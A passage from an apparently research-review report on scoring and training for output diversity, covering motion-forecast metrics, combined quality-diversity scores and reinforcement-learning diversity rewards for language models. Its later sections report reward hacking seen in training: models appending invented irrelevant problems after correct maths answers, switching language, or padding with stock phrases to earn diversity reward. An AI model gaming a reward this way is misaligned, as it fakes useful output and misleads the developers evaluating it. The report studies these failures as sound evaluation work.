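These results suggest that faulty limbs raise APD, but the pattern isn't consistent. BeLFusion and SkeletonDiffusion have nearly the same APD, yet BeLFusion has more than twice as much stretching. On Human3.6M, a smaller dataset, MotionDiff had the worst stretching but an APD of only 7.25, while GSPS had much less stretching and an APD of 14.76. A high APD alone therefore doesn't show that a model produces distorted bodies.

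A model's APD can also rise because its input is less accurate. In a different experiment, Curreli and colleagues added errors of up to 2 centimetres to a quarter of the observed joint positions in another dataset. CoMusion's APD rose 26%, from 11.40 to 14.40, even though the possible futures were the same as before. Its mean stretching also rose, from 4.01 to 6.21. BeLFusion's APD hardly changed, so this doesn't happen with every model.

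Forecasts can also become more varied without becoming more distorted. One version of SkeletonDiffusion generated a single forecast at each training step and corrected it towards the real future. The final version generated 50 forecasts at each step and corrected only the closest one. Its APD was higher (9.46, compared with 4.98), and its mean stretching was slightly lower.

### Comparing the spread with real futures

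The average pairwise distance error (APDE) treats too much spread as a fault, just like too little:

APDE = |APD of the forecasts − APD of real futures|.

A recording has only one real future, so evaluators search the test data for people whose last observed pose is similar and use what those people did next as additional futures. In the AMASS tests, this gave an average of 125 futures for each case.

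The model that repeats the last pose always has an APD of 0, so its APDE of 9.292 is the average APD of the real futures. DivSamp's forecasts are about 2.7 times as spread out as the real futures. DivSamp looks like the best model in the table on APD alone, but its APDE is worse than that of the model that repeats the last pose.

A model also has to vary its forecasts in the right situations. TPK's average APD of 9.283 almost equals the real average, yet its APDE is 2.265. APDE averages the size of the error in each case, so too much variety in one case can't make up for too little in another.

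However, APDE doesn't reveal why forecasts differ. BeLFusion has the best APDE on AMASS despite its distorted limbs.

The reference set of real futures is also questionable. Someone sitting down and someone standing up can pass through the same pose, so matching on a single frame may group futures that don't fit the same past. Curreli and colleagues warn about such mismatches. These mismatches probably make the reference set too varied, so a model whose predictions fit the past could seem not diverse enough.

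### Recalculating diversity without faulty movements

In an appendix, Curreli and colleagues test more directly whether faulty movements raise APD. They proceed as follows:

1. Set a threshold for limb jitter.
2. Discard every forecast that exceeds it.
3. Calculate APD from the remaining forecasts.
4. Divide the result by the model's ordinary APD.
5. Repeat with other thresholds.

SkeletonDiffusion ranks fifth of the seven trained models in the table on ordinary APD but first in this test. Curreli and colleagues conclude that it produces the most diverse movements when realism is taken into account.

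The results support a slightly weaker claim. Because the test divides by ordinary APD, it measures the fraction of its original diversity that each model keeps. DivSamp's ordinary APD is so high that 38% of it would equal SkeletonDiffusion's full APD. To show which model has the most admissible variety, an evaluator would have to report the recalculated APD itself, along with the number of forecasts that passed.

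APD may also have fallen because the test removed some real variety along with the errors. Jumps and fast turns are far from ordinary movements and may be harder to generate without jitter, so removing jittery forecasts could remove some of them too. The test still shows that much of the measured diversity depends on forecasts that fail a basic physical check.

The results become unstable when few forecasts pass. Suppose three remain, two of them 2 units apart and the third 10 units from both. Their APD is (2 + 10 + 10) / 3, or 7.3. A slightly stricter threshold could lower APD to 2 by removing the third forecast, or raise it to 10 by removing one of the other two. Curreli and colleagues see such jumps for CoMusion and TPK. In a set of 50 forecasts, each forecast belongs to only 4% of the pairs, so removing one usually matters little. With fewer than two forecasts left, APD has no pairs to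 average, and the evaluator has to decide whether to count the case as zero or leave it out.

How the evaluator combines errors over time also matters. CoMusion has less average stretching than BeLFusion, but when Curreli and colleagues rejected forecasts by their largest stretching error, fewer of CoMusion's forecasts passed. Under such a test, a forecast can fail because of a single bad moment. That is sensible for a robot that must react to every frame, but it may be too strict for someone who only wants to know where a person will be in two seconds.

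### What a physical test buys and what it misses

A hard test stops impossible outputs from raising a diversity score if the evaluator removes them before measuring the spread. Reporting a pass rate beside the ordinary score is less effective. For example, DESIRE's rF and Compliance scores reveal a problem, but they don't show how varied its valid forecasts are.

The test covers only the physical rules built into it. Park and colleagues describe forecasts that conflict with other road users as implausible, but Compliance, Occupancy and ATT don't check for collisions, so they can miss a forecast that stays in its lane and accelerates gently but passes through another car.

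A forecast can also be physically possible but make no sense in context. Curreli and colleagues show forecasts from DivSamp, and the most varied are cartwheels that don't follow from the observed movement. They also point out that these forecasts differ in geometry but hardly in meaning. Keeping limb lengths constant would not solve either problem, because people can do cartwheels.

Before relying on a threshold, an evaluator should run the test on real recordings and see how many fail. In FreeMan, a dataset of poses estimated from video, the recorded limb lengths of real people change by up to 5.6 centimetres. A baseline that repeats the last observed pose has a mean stretching error of 6.37 on FreeMan, compared with 0 on AMASS, a motion capture dataset. A threshold that works well for motion capture could therefore reject most of the real movements in FreeMan.

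## How can quality and diversity be combined in one score?

Stories, programs and ideas vary in quality by degree, whereas a car's path either stays on the road or leaves it. Researchers have proposed several ways to combine quality and diversity in one number, and the four described here all have loopholes. An evaluator can remove the bad outputs and measure the spread of the rest, multiply average quality by diversity, count the distinct valid outputs, or divide the possible outputs into cells and add up the best quality found in each.

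Two small sets help compare them. Set A has four identical copies of one valid answer. Set B has two copies of that answer and two unrelated strings of gibberish. Each set gives the user one usable answer, so a score for useful variety should not be higher for B. But the ordinary Vendi score is 1 for A and 2.83 for B. This example is original to this report, and its values come from applying the formulas in the papers below, with a quality of 1 for the valid answer and 0 for gibberish.

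### Filtering before measuring spread

Nguyen and Dieng (2024), in *Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores and Their Application to Diverse Experimental Design*, study searches for rare items, such as molecules that bind to a biological target. An experiment labels each molecule a success or a failure, and they propose judging the search by the Vendi score of the successes alone. Under this rule, A and B both score 1.

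The loophole is that the score does not penalize failures. A model that produces ten good outputs and 990 useless ones gets the same score as a model that produces only the ten good ones. That is acceptable if a program can easily discard failures, but not if each one uses up a laboratory experiment. Fixing the number of attempts in advance limits the problem.

Filtering also doesn't fix weaknesses in the spread measure. Suppose one model gives 32 valid answers, each at a distance of 0.6 from every other. A second model fails 30 times and gives two valid answers at a distance of 1 from each other. After filtering, the average pairwise distance is 0.6 for the first model and 1 for the second, although the second offers far less choice. The Vendi score handles this case much better, at about 14.5 for the first and 2 for the second.

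### Multiplying average quality by diversity

Nguyen and Dieng also define a score that needs no filter:

quality-weighted Vendi score = (average quality of the outputs) × (Vendi score).

The product of average quality and the Vendi score is interpreted as the effective number of high-quality samples. For set A, it is 1 × 1 = 1. Set B has eigenvalues of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, which give a Vendi score of 2.83. Its average quality is 0.5, so the product is about 1.41. Replacing two good copies with gibberish therefore raises the score by 41%.

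The loophole grows with the size of the set. If m of n outputs are copies of one valid answer and the rest are unrelated gibberish, the score is m^(1 − m/n). For 100 outputs, the score is highest, at about 11.2, with 24 copies and 76 strings of gibberish. Someone who took the interpretation literally would think the set had about eleven different good answers, although it has only one.

The result also depends on the order of the Vendi score. At infinite order, A and B both score 1, but adding gibberish can still raise the score in other cases. For example, a set with three copies of one valid answer and one copy of another scores 1.33, and replacing one of the three copies with gibberish raises the score to 1.5.

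Nguyen and Dieng considered another formula, which multiplies each entry of the similarity matrix by the qualities of the two outputs being compared. They rejected it because the result doesn't reliably rise with quality. For example, halving every quality doesn't change the result, because the calculation rescales the eigenvalues to add up to 1. But gibberish with a quality of 0 wouldn't affect the result either, so A and B would both score 1. The formula could therefore work well alongside a separate quality score.

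Nguyen and Dieng use the quality-weighted score mainly to choose which experiments to run next, with the estimated probability of success as the quality. To choose a batch of ten by the filtered score, a program would have to consider 1,024 combinations of success and failure for every possible batch. The weighted score requires much less computation, and an unlikely molecule from an unexplored region can be worth testing. They report 70% to 170% more effective discoveries than with existing methods. This is good evidence for using the score to guide a search, where the experiments later reveal which candidates fail. When an evaluator uses the same score to rank finished sets, no later step reveals the failures.

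### Counting distinct valid outputs

Shypula and colleagues call their measure effective semantic diversity:

effective semantic diversity = (number of different meanings among the valid outputs) / (number of all outputs).

Two programs have the same meaning if they return the same results on every test input. A and B both score 0.25 because gibberish adds nothing to the count. Repeating a good answer also adds nothing, so a duplicate has the same effect on the score as a failure.

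The score has a loophole because the programming tasks specify an input format, an example input and a function signature, but no required result. A program that always returns 1 and one that always returns 2 would both be valid and would count as different, so a model could get a perfect score with 32 such programs. There is no sign that any model in the study did this, but a model trained on the score might well learn to.

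The score also falls as the sample grows. A model that can produce only ten kinds of program scores at most 0.31 with 32 outputs and 0.03 with 320. When Shypula and colleagues compare only the valid programs, whose number differs between models, they instead measure the share of pairs that differ in meaning.

The printed formula for that pairwise version seems to contain a mistake. It assigns a difference of 0 if both programs are invalid, or if both are valid and have the same meaning, and 1 otherwise. A valid program paired with an invalid one therefore counts as different. Set A scores 0, but set B scores 0.67 because four of its six pairs are mixed. It's unclear from the appendix what Shypula and colleagues intended, because its analysis has no category for invalid programs. According to the appendix, they use the simple count for most experiments and the pairwise version only for valid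 programs, where mixed pairs can't occur, so their results should be unaffected. But applying the printed formula to unfiltered outputs would reward mixing invalid programs with valid ones.

For stories, where no program can check meaning, they use a graded version:

difference between two stories = (quality of the first) × (quality of the second) × (1 − similarity).

A mixed pair now counts for nothing if the bad story has a quality of 0, and A and B both score 0.

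### Adding up the best quality in each cell

Quality-diversity (QD) optimisation is a field that searches for many good solutions that behave differently. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization*, give the example of painting a portrait. Quality is the likeness to the sitter, while the palette, brushwork and degree of abstraction define a behaviour space. A program divides this space into cells and keeps the best portrait in each:

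QD score = sum, over all occupied cells, of the highest quality in the cell.

A and B both score 1 if gibberish has a quality of 0. Duplicates don't raise the score, because only the best solution in each cell counts.

This score can be gamed because many weak solutions can outweigh fewer good ones. Suppose there are 100 cells. Twenty excellent portraits in different cells, each with a quality of 0.9, score 18 in total. A hundred poor portraits, one in each cell and each with a quality of 0.2, score 20. An evaluator can prevent this by ignoring every portrait below a minimum quality.

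Counting cells can also misstate diversity. Two nearly identical portraits count twice if a boundary falls between them, and two portraits in the same large cell count once even if they are quite different. Each added property also multiplies the number of cells. With ten divisions per property, two properties give 100 cells and seven give ten million.

Hedayatian and Nikolaidis replace the cells with a continuous measure, the Soft QD Score. They compare each solution to a lamp whose brightness is its quality and whose light fades with distance. Each point in the behaviour space takes the value of the brightest light it receives from any single lamp, and the score adds up these values over the whole space. Adding a solution never lowers the score, which is sensible for a growing collection, but even a weak solution raises it if placed in an empty region.

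Hedayatian and Nikolaidis's algorithm maximises an approximation of the Soft QD Score that is easier to compute. Apart from a constant factor, the approximation is the sum of the qualities minus a penalty for each pair of similar solutions. Set A has a total quality of 4 and six pairs with a penalty of 1 each, so its value is −2. Set B has a total quality of 2 and a penalty of 1, so its value is 1. The two sets have the same Soft QD Score. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis explain that the approximation becomes more accurate as solutions move apart, so it can work well as a search objective and still be unsuitable for judging a repetitive set.

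### What happens when the judge is lenient

So far, gibberish has had a quality of exactly 0. Many judges are less strict, and on a scale from 1 to 10 even the worst output gets a 1. The table shows the results when the judge gives each string of gibberish 0.2. The rules with a cut-off accept outputs with a quality of at least 0.5, and each string of gibberish falls in its own cell of the grid.

| Score | Set A | Set B, gibberish at 0 | Set B, gibberish at 0.2 |
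|---|---|---|---|
| Vendi score after filtering | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Quality-weighted Vendi score | 1 | 1.41 | 1.70 |
| Share of distinct valid outputs | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Graded difference between pairs | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |
| QD score | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |

Only the two rules with a cut-off still give A and B the same score. The others give partial credit for partial quality, so a judge who overrates bad outputs also inflates their contribution to diversity.

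### How tuned models overtake base models

Shypula and colleagues found the reversal, with tuned models ahead once validity counts, by comparing models within the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families. Some of the tuned models had only supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. Others also had preference tuning, either by reinforcement learning or by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

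The programming test had 108 open-ended tasks adapted from programming competitions. Each model wrote 32 programs per task for each of three prompt styles. The creative writing test used 100 story prompts, and a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, judged the quality of the stories and the similarity of pairs.

On the programming tasks, preference-tuned models scored 2.29 standard deviations below base models on embedding distance, which ignores quality, but 1.29 above them on effective semantic diversity. Compared with supervised models, they scored 1.86 lower on embedding distance and 0.77 higher on effective semantic diversity. The paper treats effect sizes above 0.8 as large.

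The results for stories are less clear. The table shows scores out of 100 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models, averaged over the three prompt styles. Tulu 3 is a family of tuned models built on Llama 3.1.

| Model | Judged quality | Difference, ignoring quality | Effective semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 32.9 | 71.7 | 9.3 |
| Tulu 3, supervised | 57.2 | 58.6 | 19.4 |
| Tulu 3, DPO | 88.4 | 31.6 | 19.2 |
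| Tulu 3, reinforcement learning (PPO) | 89.1 | 28.2 | 18.8 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 28.6 | 51.0 | 4.0 |

All three Tulu models score about twice as high as the base model on the combined measure, although their stories are more alike than the base model's. But Llama 3.1 Instruct scores below the base model on every measure. Its judged quality is surprisingly low for a tuned model, which could be caused by a problem with the prompts.

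Shypula and colleagues also report that DPO models beat supervised ones on stories, with an effect size of 0.96. In the raw scores, however, the average difference in effective semantic diversity across the 12 matched pairs of supervised and DPO models is only about 0.02 points out of 100. The raw scores for stories therefore support an advantage of the Tulu models over base models, but not a further gain from DPO. An earlier workshop version of the paper claimed only that preference tuning preserves semantic diversity.

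The formula for stories also favours quality heavily, because it weights each pair by the product of the two stories' quality scores. When average quality rises from 0.33 to 0.89, the weight of a typical pair rises from about 0.11 to 0.79, so the stories could become much more alike before the score fell. A combined score can therefore hide a loss of variety as well as reward nonsense.

### Does post-training reduce diversity?

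Post-training is the tuning that turns a base model into a finished one. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models, whose developers released a copy after each stage of training, and sampled 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks.

The Think models, which reason at length before answering, lost 62% of the base model's embedding diversity in supervised fine-tuning and ended with 38% of it. The Instruct models, which answer directly, lost 38% in supervised fine-tuning and another 23 percentage points with DPO, and ended with 34%. Models trained with only reinforcement learning kept 93% but were much less accurate.

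Karouzos and colleagues link the early loss of diversity in the Think models to their supervised data, which came from only two teacher models. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. The Instruct models, which recovered some diversity with data from more sources, started from the supervised Think model, so they differ in training history as well as data.

Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much of the loss in diversity came from removing errors by comparing the drop among all outputs with the drop among correct ones. When they counted only correct outputs, 83% of the drop remained on a test of instructions that a program can check, 57% to 64% on mathematics, 38% on one set of programming tasks and less than 10% on another. Some of the lost diversity was therefore just variety among mistakes, but the share depends heavily on the task.

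The two studies mostly agree on what happened but count different things. Suppose a base model and a tuned model each write 32 programs. The base model produces 8 valid programs with 7 different meanings, and the tuned model produces 24 valid programs with 12 different meanings. Effective semantic diversity measures distinct valid programs per attempt, which is higher for the tuned model (12 out of 32, compared with 7 out of 32). Karouzos and colleagues' analysis of correct outputs is closer to measuring the share of valid programs that are duplicates, which is half for the tuned model and one in eight for the base model.

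Karouzos and colleagues cite the earlier study as showing that preference-tuned models keep more diversity among high-quality outputs. This is misleading because those models' valid programs contain more duplicates. The same pattern appears for stories. Diversity measured without regard to quality fell by about 61% from the base model to the PPO model in the table above, and by 63% from the Olmo base model to the finished Think and Instruct models. The measures differ, so the close match is partly luck, but both show a large loss.

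The reversal did not extend to variety on mathematics problems, where tuned models gave many more correct answers, often 15 out of 16 instead of about 8 or 9, but not more varied ones. The base model's correct answers amounted to about 1.7 effective kinds, and those of the tuned models to between 1.3 and 1.6 on most of the tasks with checkable answers. Vendi scores tend to rise with sample size, and the base model had fewer correct answers, so its lead is probably understated. A problem with one correct answer leaves much less room for different valid results than an open-ended programming task does.

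This narrowing can reduce the gain from majority voting, in which a program takes several answers from a model and keeps the most common one. Karouzos and colleagues compared two models that each solved about 49% of algebra problems on the first attempt. The one with twice as much diversity among its correct answers gained 15% from voting, and the other gained 7%.

Which model is better therefore depends partly on the number of attempts. A tuned model is probably better for 32 attempts. Over millions of attempts, a base model might produce more distinct working programs, but neither study tests samples that large.

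### Who decides what is good enough?

Any rule with a cut-off needs a way to decide which outputs pass. A program can check a fixed rule, such as whether code runs, or use a simulator, as in the physical tests for vehicles and bodies. Scores such as precision are based on how close outputs are to reference data. For stories and ideas, researchers usually use a language model as the judge.

All of these tests are sometimes wrong. Nguyen and Dieng give the example of materials for storing toxic gas, where the best candidate in a simulation may be impossible to make. Scientists with only that candidate would have wasted their effort, but those with several different candidates would have a better chance that one works. Real variety is therefore especially valuable when the quality test is unreliable.

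Language models are harder to assess as judges. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) asked a language model which of two sets of sentences was more diverse, and it agreed with people 80.6% of the time. That is reasonable for judging diversity, but it doesn't show that a judge can set a quality threshold well. The paper also found that scores based on wording often fail on low-quality sentences but are reliable on high-quality ones, which is another reason to filter out low-quality outputs before measuring diversity. Karouzos and colleagues treat their judge's results only as supplementary evidence, because such judges have known limitations on creative and value-laden tasks. They used the same judge as Shypula and colleagues, GPT-4.1 mini, so the two studies could share its errors about quality.

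A threshold that is too lax most inflates the measured diversity of models that repeat themselves and fail often, while one that is too strict most lowers it for models with varied valid answers. Suppose a model gives 60 copies of one valid answer and 40 different failures. Wrongly accepting 5% of the failures adds two outputs, which raises the count of distinct valid outputs from 1 to 3. Wrongly rejecting 5% of the valid answers removes three copies, but the count stays at 1. For a model with 60 different valid answers, the same rate of wrong rejections lowers the count from 60 to 57.

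The threshold can also decide which model wins. Suppose one model offers five different story ideas, each scoring 0.8 for quality, and another offers eight, three scoring 0.8 and five scoring 0.65. The second model leads by eight ideas to five at a threshold of 0.6, but trails by three to five at 0.7. Evaluators should report the count at several thresholds, particularly when the quality scores come from a judge and a difference of 0.1 may mean little.

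### When two numbers are better than one

Every combined score determines how much extra diversity can make up for lower quality. The quality-weighted Vendi score, for example, gives two effective kinds of output with an average quality of 1 the same score as four kinds with an average quality of 0.5. A novelist looking for ideas might accept that trade-off, but someone who will run a generated program without checking it should not. If users' needs are unknown or vary, it is better to report quality and diversity separately and let users decide how to weigh them.

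Some recent papers report diversity and quality separately. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the share of distinct outputs beside a judge's quality score from 0 to 100. *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) measures differences in wording and in meaning, and since neither measure accounts for quality, a separate quality score is essential. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) plots 11 diversity scores against 2 quality scores. Its method did better than the alternatives in every comparison based on meaning and most of those based on wording, so the result is unlikely to depend on one convenient score. The paper then averages the comparisons, which can hide the exceptions.

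Separate quality and diversity scores can still mislead if both cover all outputs, as with the 19 identical good answers and one string of gibberish. A better pair is the share of outputs that pass the quality test and the number of distinct outputs among those that pass. Set A scores 100% and 1, while set B scores 50% and 1, so B offers no more choice than A and half of its outputs fail.

A single score is still necessary when a program has to choose automatically, for example when it picks the next batch of experiments or when a developer trains a model with a quality gate. It can also be appropriate when the use is specific enough to determine how much quality to trade for diversity. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) describes an earlier score, user-perceived utility, which combines uniqueness and quality and gives less credit to later answers. That suits someone who reads a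 list from the top and soon loses patience. The paper uses a different score because it measures how much of the range of valid answers a model covers, regardless of order.

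## What do language models learn when they are rewarded for diversity?

Developers who train a model for diversity usually have it write several answers to the same prompt and then compare them. Most of the methods below build on Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm with these steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, typically between four and ten.
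2. Each answer gets a reward for quality. It comes either from a program that checks the final answer or from a reward model, a separate model trained to predict which answers people prefer.
3. Each answer also gets a reward for differing from the rest of the group.
4. The algorithm combines the two rewards, subtracts the group's average and usually divides by the group's standard deviation.
5. Training makes answers with a positive result more likely and answers with a negative result less likely.

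Step 4 can give a small diversity reward a large effect. Suppose all four answers in a group are correct and get 1 for quality, and their diversity rewards are 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. If the developer gives diversity a weight of 0.1, the totals are 1.04, 1.04, 1.04 and 1.06, and step 4 turns the last total into about 1.73. A weight of 0.001 would give the same result, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight. On problems that a model already solves reliably, it therefore learns only from differences in diversity, whether or not those differences are useful.

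### The determinant as a reward

Chen and colleagues, who ran the experiment with city recommendations, call their method Diversity Quality Optimisation (DQO). For a prompt x and answers y₁ to yₖ, training maximises the expected value of

Σ r(x, yᵢ) + α log det(L) − β KL,

where r is the quality reward and L is the similarity matrix of the answers' embeddings. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is a penalty for moving far from the model's starting behaviour. The weights α and β control how much diversity and this penalty count.

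The objective lets a model trade quality for diversity. If α is 1, making the determinant about 2.7 times larger offsets the loss of one point of total quality reward. In Chen and colleagues' geometric description, an answer's meaning sets the direction of a vector and its reward sets the length, and training favours groups of answers whose vectors span a large volume.

Two identical answers make the determinant 0 and its logarithm minus infinity, which would destabilise training. Chen and colleagues therefore add the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. They also calculate a separate reward for each answer by comparing the group with and without it:

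diversity reward for answer i = α log[det(L + I) / det(L₋ᵢ + I)],

where L₋ᵢ is the matrix without answer i. Suppose α is 1 and a group has two identical answers and one unrelated answer. The determinant of L + I is 6. It falls to 4 without one of the copies and to 3 without the unrelated answer. Each copy therefore gets log(6/4), or 0.41, and the unrelated answer gets log(6/3), or 0.69. *Forty Shades of Blue* describes DQO as giving every answer in a group the same reward, but that is only true of the original objective.

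The identity matrix also limits how much diversity can outweigh quality. When Chen and colleagues multiplied it by 0.1 on an instruction-following task, the share of distinct four-word sequences rose from 0.69 to 0.96, but the average quality score fell from 6.56 to 3.44. Even the best of ten answers fell from 8.74 to 6.38.

### Two cities take over

When Chen and colleagues replaced the determinant with APD in the city experiment, two cities made up 85 of the 100 recommendations, as we would expect from a score that favours distant clusters.

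The determinant did better, with eleven cities compared with four, but seven of the eleven appeared only once, so the count overstates its advantage. Two recommendations drawn at random name different cities about 6% of the time after training on quality alone, 62% after training on APD and 71% after training on the determinant. Most of the improvement therefore came from adding a diversity reward of either kind, and using the determinant instead of APD added a smaller gain.

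### Correct answers with irrelevant endings

Chen and colleagues found the irrelevant endings, such as the question about powers of five, when they trained a model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The quality reward depended only on the final answer, so text after the answer did not affect it.

Without the added text, correct solutions to such simple problems would probably have been very similar and earned little for diversity.

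Chen and colleagues tried to stop the endings by multiplying the diversity reward by the similarity between the prompt and the answer, so that irrelevant text would earn less. With this reward, a model was given a problem about how many hours Bobby's lunches and breaks add up to in five days. It correctly answered 5, then invented a problem about how long Bobby has to walk his dog if it eats seven meals. The new text had the same name, units and style as the prompt, so it stayed close to it in the embedding while still adding something different.

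Chen and colleagues say the endings disappeared when a reward model judged the whole answer. They don't report how often the endings occurred under either reward, so the evidence is two examples and their own observation. The remedy also replaces an exact check with a model that can be wrong. A model could get around the simpler-seeming fix of deleting everything after the final answer before measuring diversity, by putting the irrelevant text before the answer.

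With the reward model, DQO modestly raised the share of GSM8K problems solved at least once in ten attempts, from 87.9% to 91.2%, while the share solved on the first attempt barely changed, from 76.8% to 76.3%. The gain is useful evidence because the model earned no reward for solving a problem within ten attempts. A competing method that favours unlikely answers scored about twice as high as DQO on distinct four-word sequences (0.86 compared with 0.42), but solved only 80.4% of problems in ten attempts, fewer than the model trained on quality alone.

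The evidence for other tasks is weaker, because the reward model used in training also supplied the quality scores. Chen and colleagues asked people to compare DQO with ordinary training on 18 prompts. The raters found DQO's answers more diverse on 17 prompts and equally diverse on the other, but they weren't asked which answers were better. Across the 18 pairs of scores listed, the correlation between these ratings and a language model judge's is only about 0.41, though Chen and colleagues describe the two as highly correlated.

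### Grouping answers by meaning

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, replaced embedding distance with a classifier that decides whether two answers mean the same thing. An answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning. Their method, DARLING, then multiplies this by quality:

reward = quality × diversity.

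If eight answers are equally good but seven of them are equivalent, each of those seven gets 1/7 of its quality reward and the eighth gets its full reward. In mathematics, a wrong answer has a quality of 0, so multiplying quality by diversity also ensures that it gets no reward, however different it is from the others.

Li and colleagues compared the classifier with a simpler measure, the share of an answer's four-word sequences that appear in no other answer. The table shows results for general instructions with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and for competition mathematics with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The win rate comes from a language model judge, and the number of distinct answers comes from the NoveltyBench test.

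| Reward | Win rate | Distinct answers | Maths, first attempt | Maths, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.9% | 5.28 | 14.3% | 50.2% |
| Quality only | 48.7% | 2.08 | 23.4% | 53.4% |
| Quality × distinct word sequences | 53.8% | 3.59 | 22.5% | 54.5% |
| Quality × distinct meanings | 55.2% | 5.49 | 26.9% | 61.0% |

With the word-based reward, the model often switched to another language or commented on the problem's difficulty. Both add new word sequences without adding a new solution. The model gamed this reward even though it, too, was given only for correct answers.

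The mathematics results are the strongest evidence for DARLING, because a program checked the answers to problems that weren't used in training. The number of distinct answers on NoveltyBench is weaker evidence, because NoveltyBench counts them with a classifier trained on the same human judgements that Li and colleagues used to train their own. If the two classifiers make the same mistakes, a model that learned to exploit those mistakes would also score well on NoveltyBench.

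The extra variety can come with extra words. In one example, a user asks the larger Llama model for a single shop to try first for a leather wallet and says that no explanation is needed. Before training, the model answered "Amazon" four times. After training, it suggested Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, which is a real improvement in choice, but it added several sentences of product details to each suggestion. Li and colleagues count the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully distinct because they give different reasons, but someone who only wanted the name of a shop would consider them the same answer.

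Multiplication can also have an odd effect if the quality scores are not shifted to be positive. An answer with a quality of −2 would get −2 if it were unique but close to 0 if it resembled the others. Bad answers would then score higher when they are alike. This at least doesn't encourage varied nonsense, but it may discourage the model from trying something new.

Li and colleagues also stopped dividing by the group's standard deviation in step 4, because the division magnifies meaningless differences when a reward model's scores are close together. This raised DARLING's number of distinct answers from 3.35 to 5.49. Switching the diversity measure from word sequences to meanings, with the division still in place, raised the number less, from 2.79 to 3.35. How the algorithm processes the reward can therefore matter more than the choice of diversity measure.

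### Diversity rewards for correct answers only

*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* adds the diversity reward to the reward for correctness instead of multiplying them. It measures diversity by how few word sequences an answer shares with the others and by the fraction of its formulas that appear in no other answer. As safeguards, its method, DIVER, gives the diversity reward only to correct answers, caps it, and lowers its weight during training.

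The paper tested the first safeguard by changing which answers could earn the reward. When all answers or only wrong ones could earn it, answers became much longer and accuracy on test problems fell sharply. A length penalty kept answers short, but accuracy was still poor, so length was only the most visible symptom. Neither problem appeared when only correct answers could earn the reward.

Averaged over six mathematics tests, DIVER scored 43.1 with both measures combined, compared with 40.7 for a version of GRPO without a diversity reward. On three tests of science and general knowledge, it scored 58.8 compared with 55.2. These tests matter more for detecting gaming, because unusual formulas can't raise a score on them directly. The largest reported gain is less reliable because it reflects a difference of two problems in a 30-problem mathematics competition from 2025. With 32 attempts at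 each problem, DIVER solved 50%, 6.7 percentage points more than the next best method.

The safeguards don't rule out the endings that Chen and colleagues found, because those also followed correct answers. Suppose a correct solution has four formulas, all of which appear in other solutions, so its formula score is 0. If the model adds four irrelevant formulas that appear in no other solution, the score rises to 0.5. The maximum limits the extra reward from this padding but doesn't eliminate it. A language model judge ranked DIVER's solutions first 76.4% of the time on criteria that included relevance and efficiency, which suggests that such padding was not common.

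The paper also presents a proof that its diversity reward doesn't change the optimal behaviour. This is hard to reconcile with its formula, which gives a complete answer a bonus proportional to its diversity. A model that always gives the same correct solution is optimal if only correctness counts, but not once the bonus is added. The experiments with wrong answers are a better guide to the risk than the proof.

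### A threshold for open-ended answers

Requests for a metaphor or a research idea have no correct answer to check. *Forty Shades of Blue* therefore sets a threshold for each prompt, based on how a reward model scored five answers from the original model:

threshold = lowest score + α × (highest score − average score).

This α is a separate setting from the one in DQO. If the five scores are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 and α is 0.5, the threshold is 3, so an answer could earn the full diversity reward despite being worse than the original model's average. Such a threshold excludes nonsense but can admit mediocre answers. A separate quality reward still favours better answers, but it levels off at scores well above the threshold.

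Above the threshold, an answer's diversity is its distance from the nearest other answer. An answer identical to another therefore gets 0 however far away the rest are, which prevents the clusters seen in the city experiment. The model writes six answers, each after an instruction such as "You are role 3", and learns to answer differently in each role. Without a role, it is supposed to answer normally. The reward also penalizes answers that are too long, use the wrong language or mention the role.

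When asked 100 times for a shade of blue, the trained model named 40 different shades, while the original named 18. Its average accuracy on seven tests of general ability rose from 62.9% to 73.2%. These tests are independent of the reward used in training, but the paper ran them without roles. They show that the model can still answer ordinary questions, but they are weak evidence of how good its varied answers are. The paper nevertheless uses this accuracy to measure quality in its main comparison of quality with diversity.

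Where the paper did score the varied answers directly, quality sometimes fell. When the model reasoned before answering, embedding diversity on NoveltyBench rose from 0.258 to 0.800, while quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39. Diversity rose much less, from 0.510 to 0.589, when measured by a classifier trained to recognise whether answers differ in meaning. The two diversity scales aren't directly comparable, but embedding diversity, the measure closest to the trained reward, improved most.

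One of the paper's own examples also raises doubts. When asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books, the original model answered *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times. The trained model also suggested *The Great Gatsby*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Fire*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. This list is more varied, but four of the six titles contain "night", and *The Night Fire*, a crime novel, is a doubtful answer.

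The penalties did not stop every form of padding. When the researchers trained a different model, GLM-4-9B, it began answers with unnecessary phrases such as "As a model", because the reward model tends to score longer text higher. Removing these phrases raised its quality score on NoveltyBench from 2.74 to 3.30, still below the original model's 4.14. The gate relies on the same reward model, so it can't correct this bias.

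### Rewarding variety in genre, style and tone

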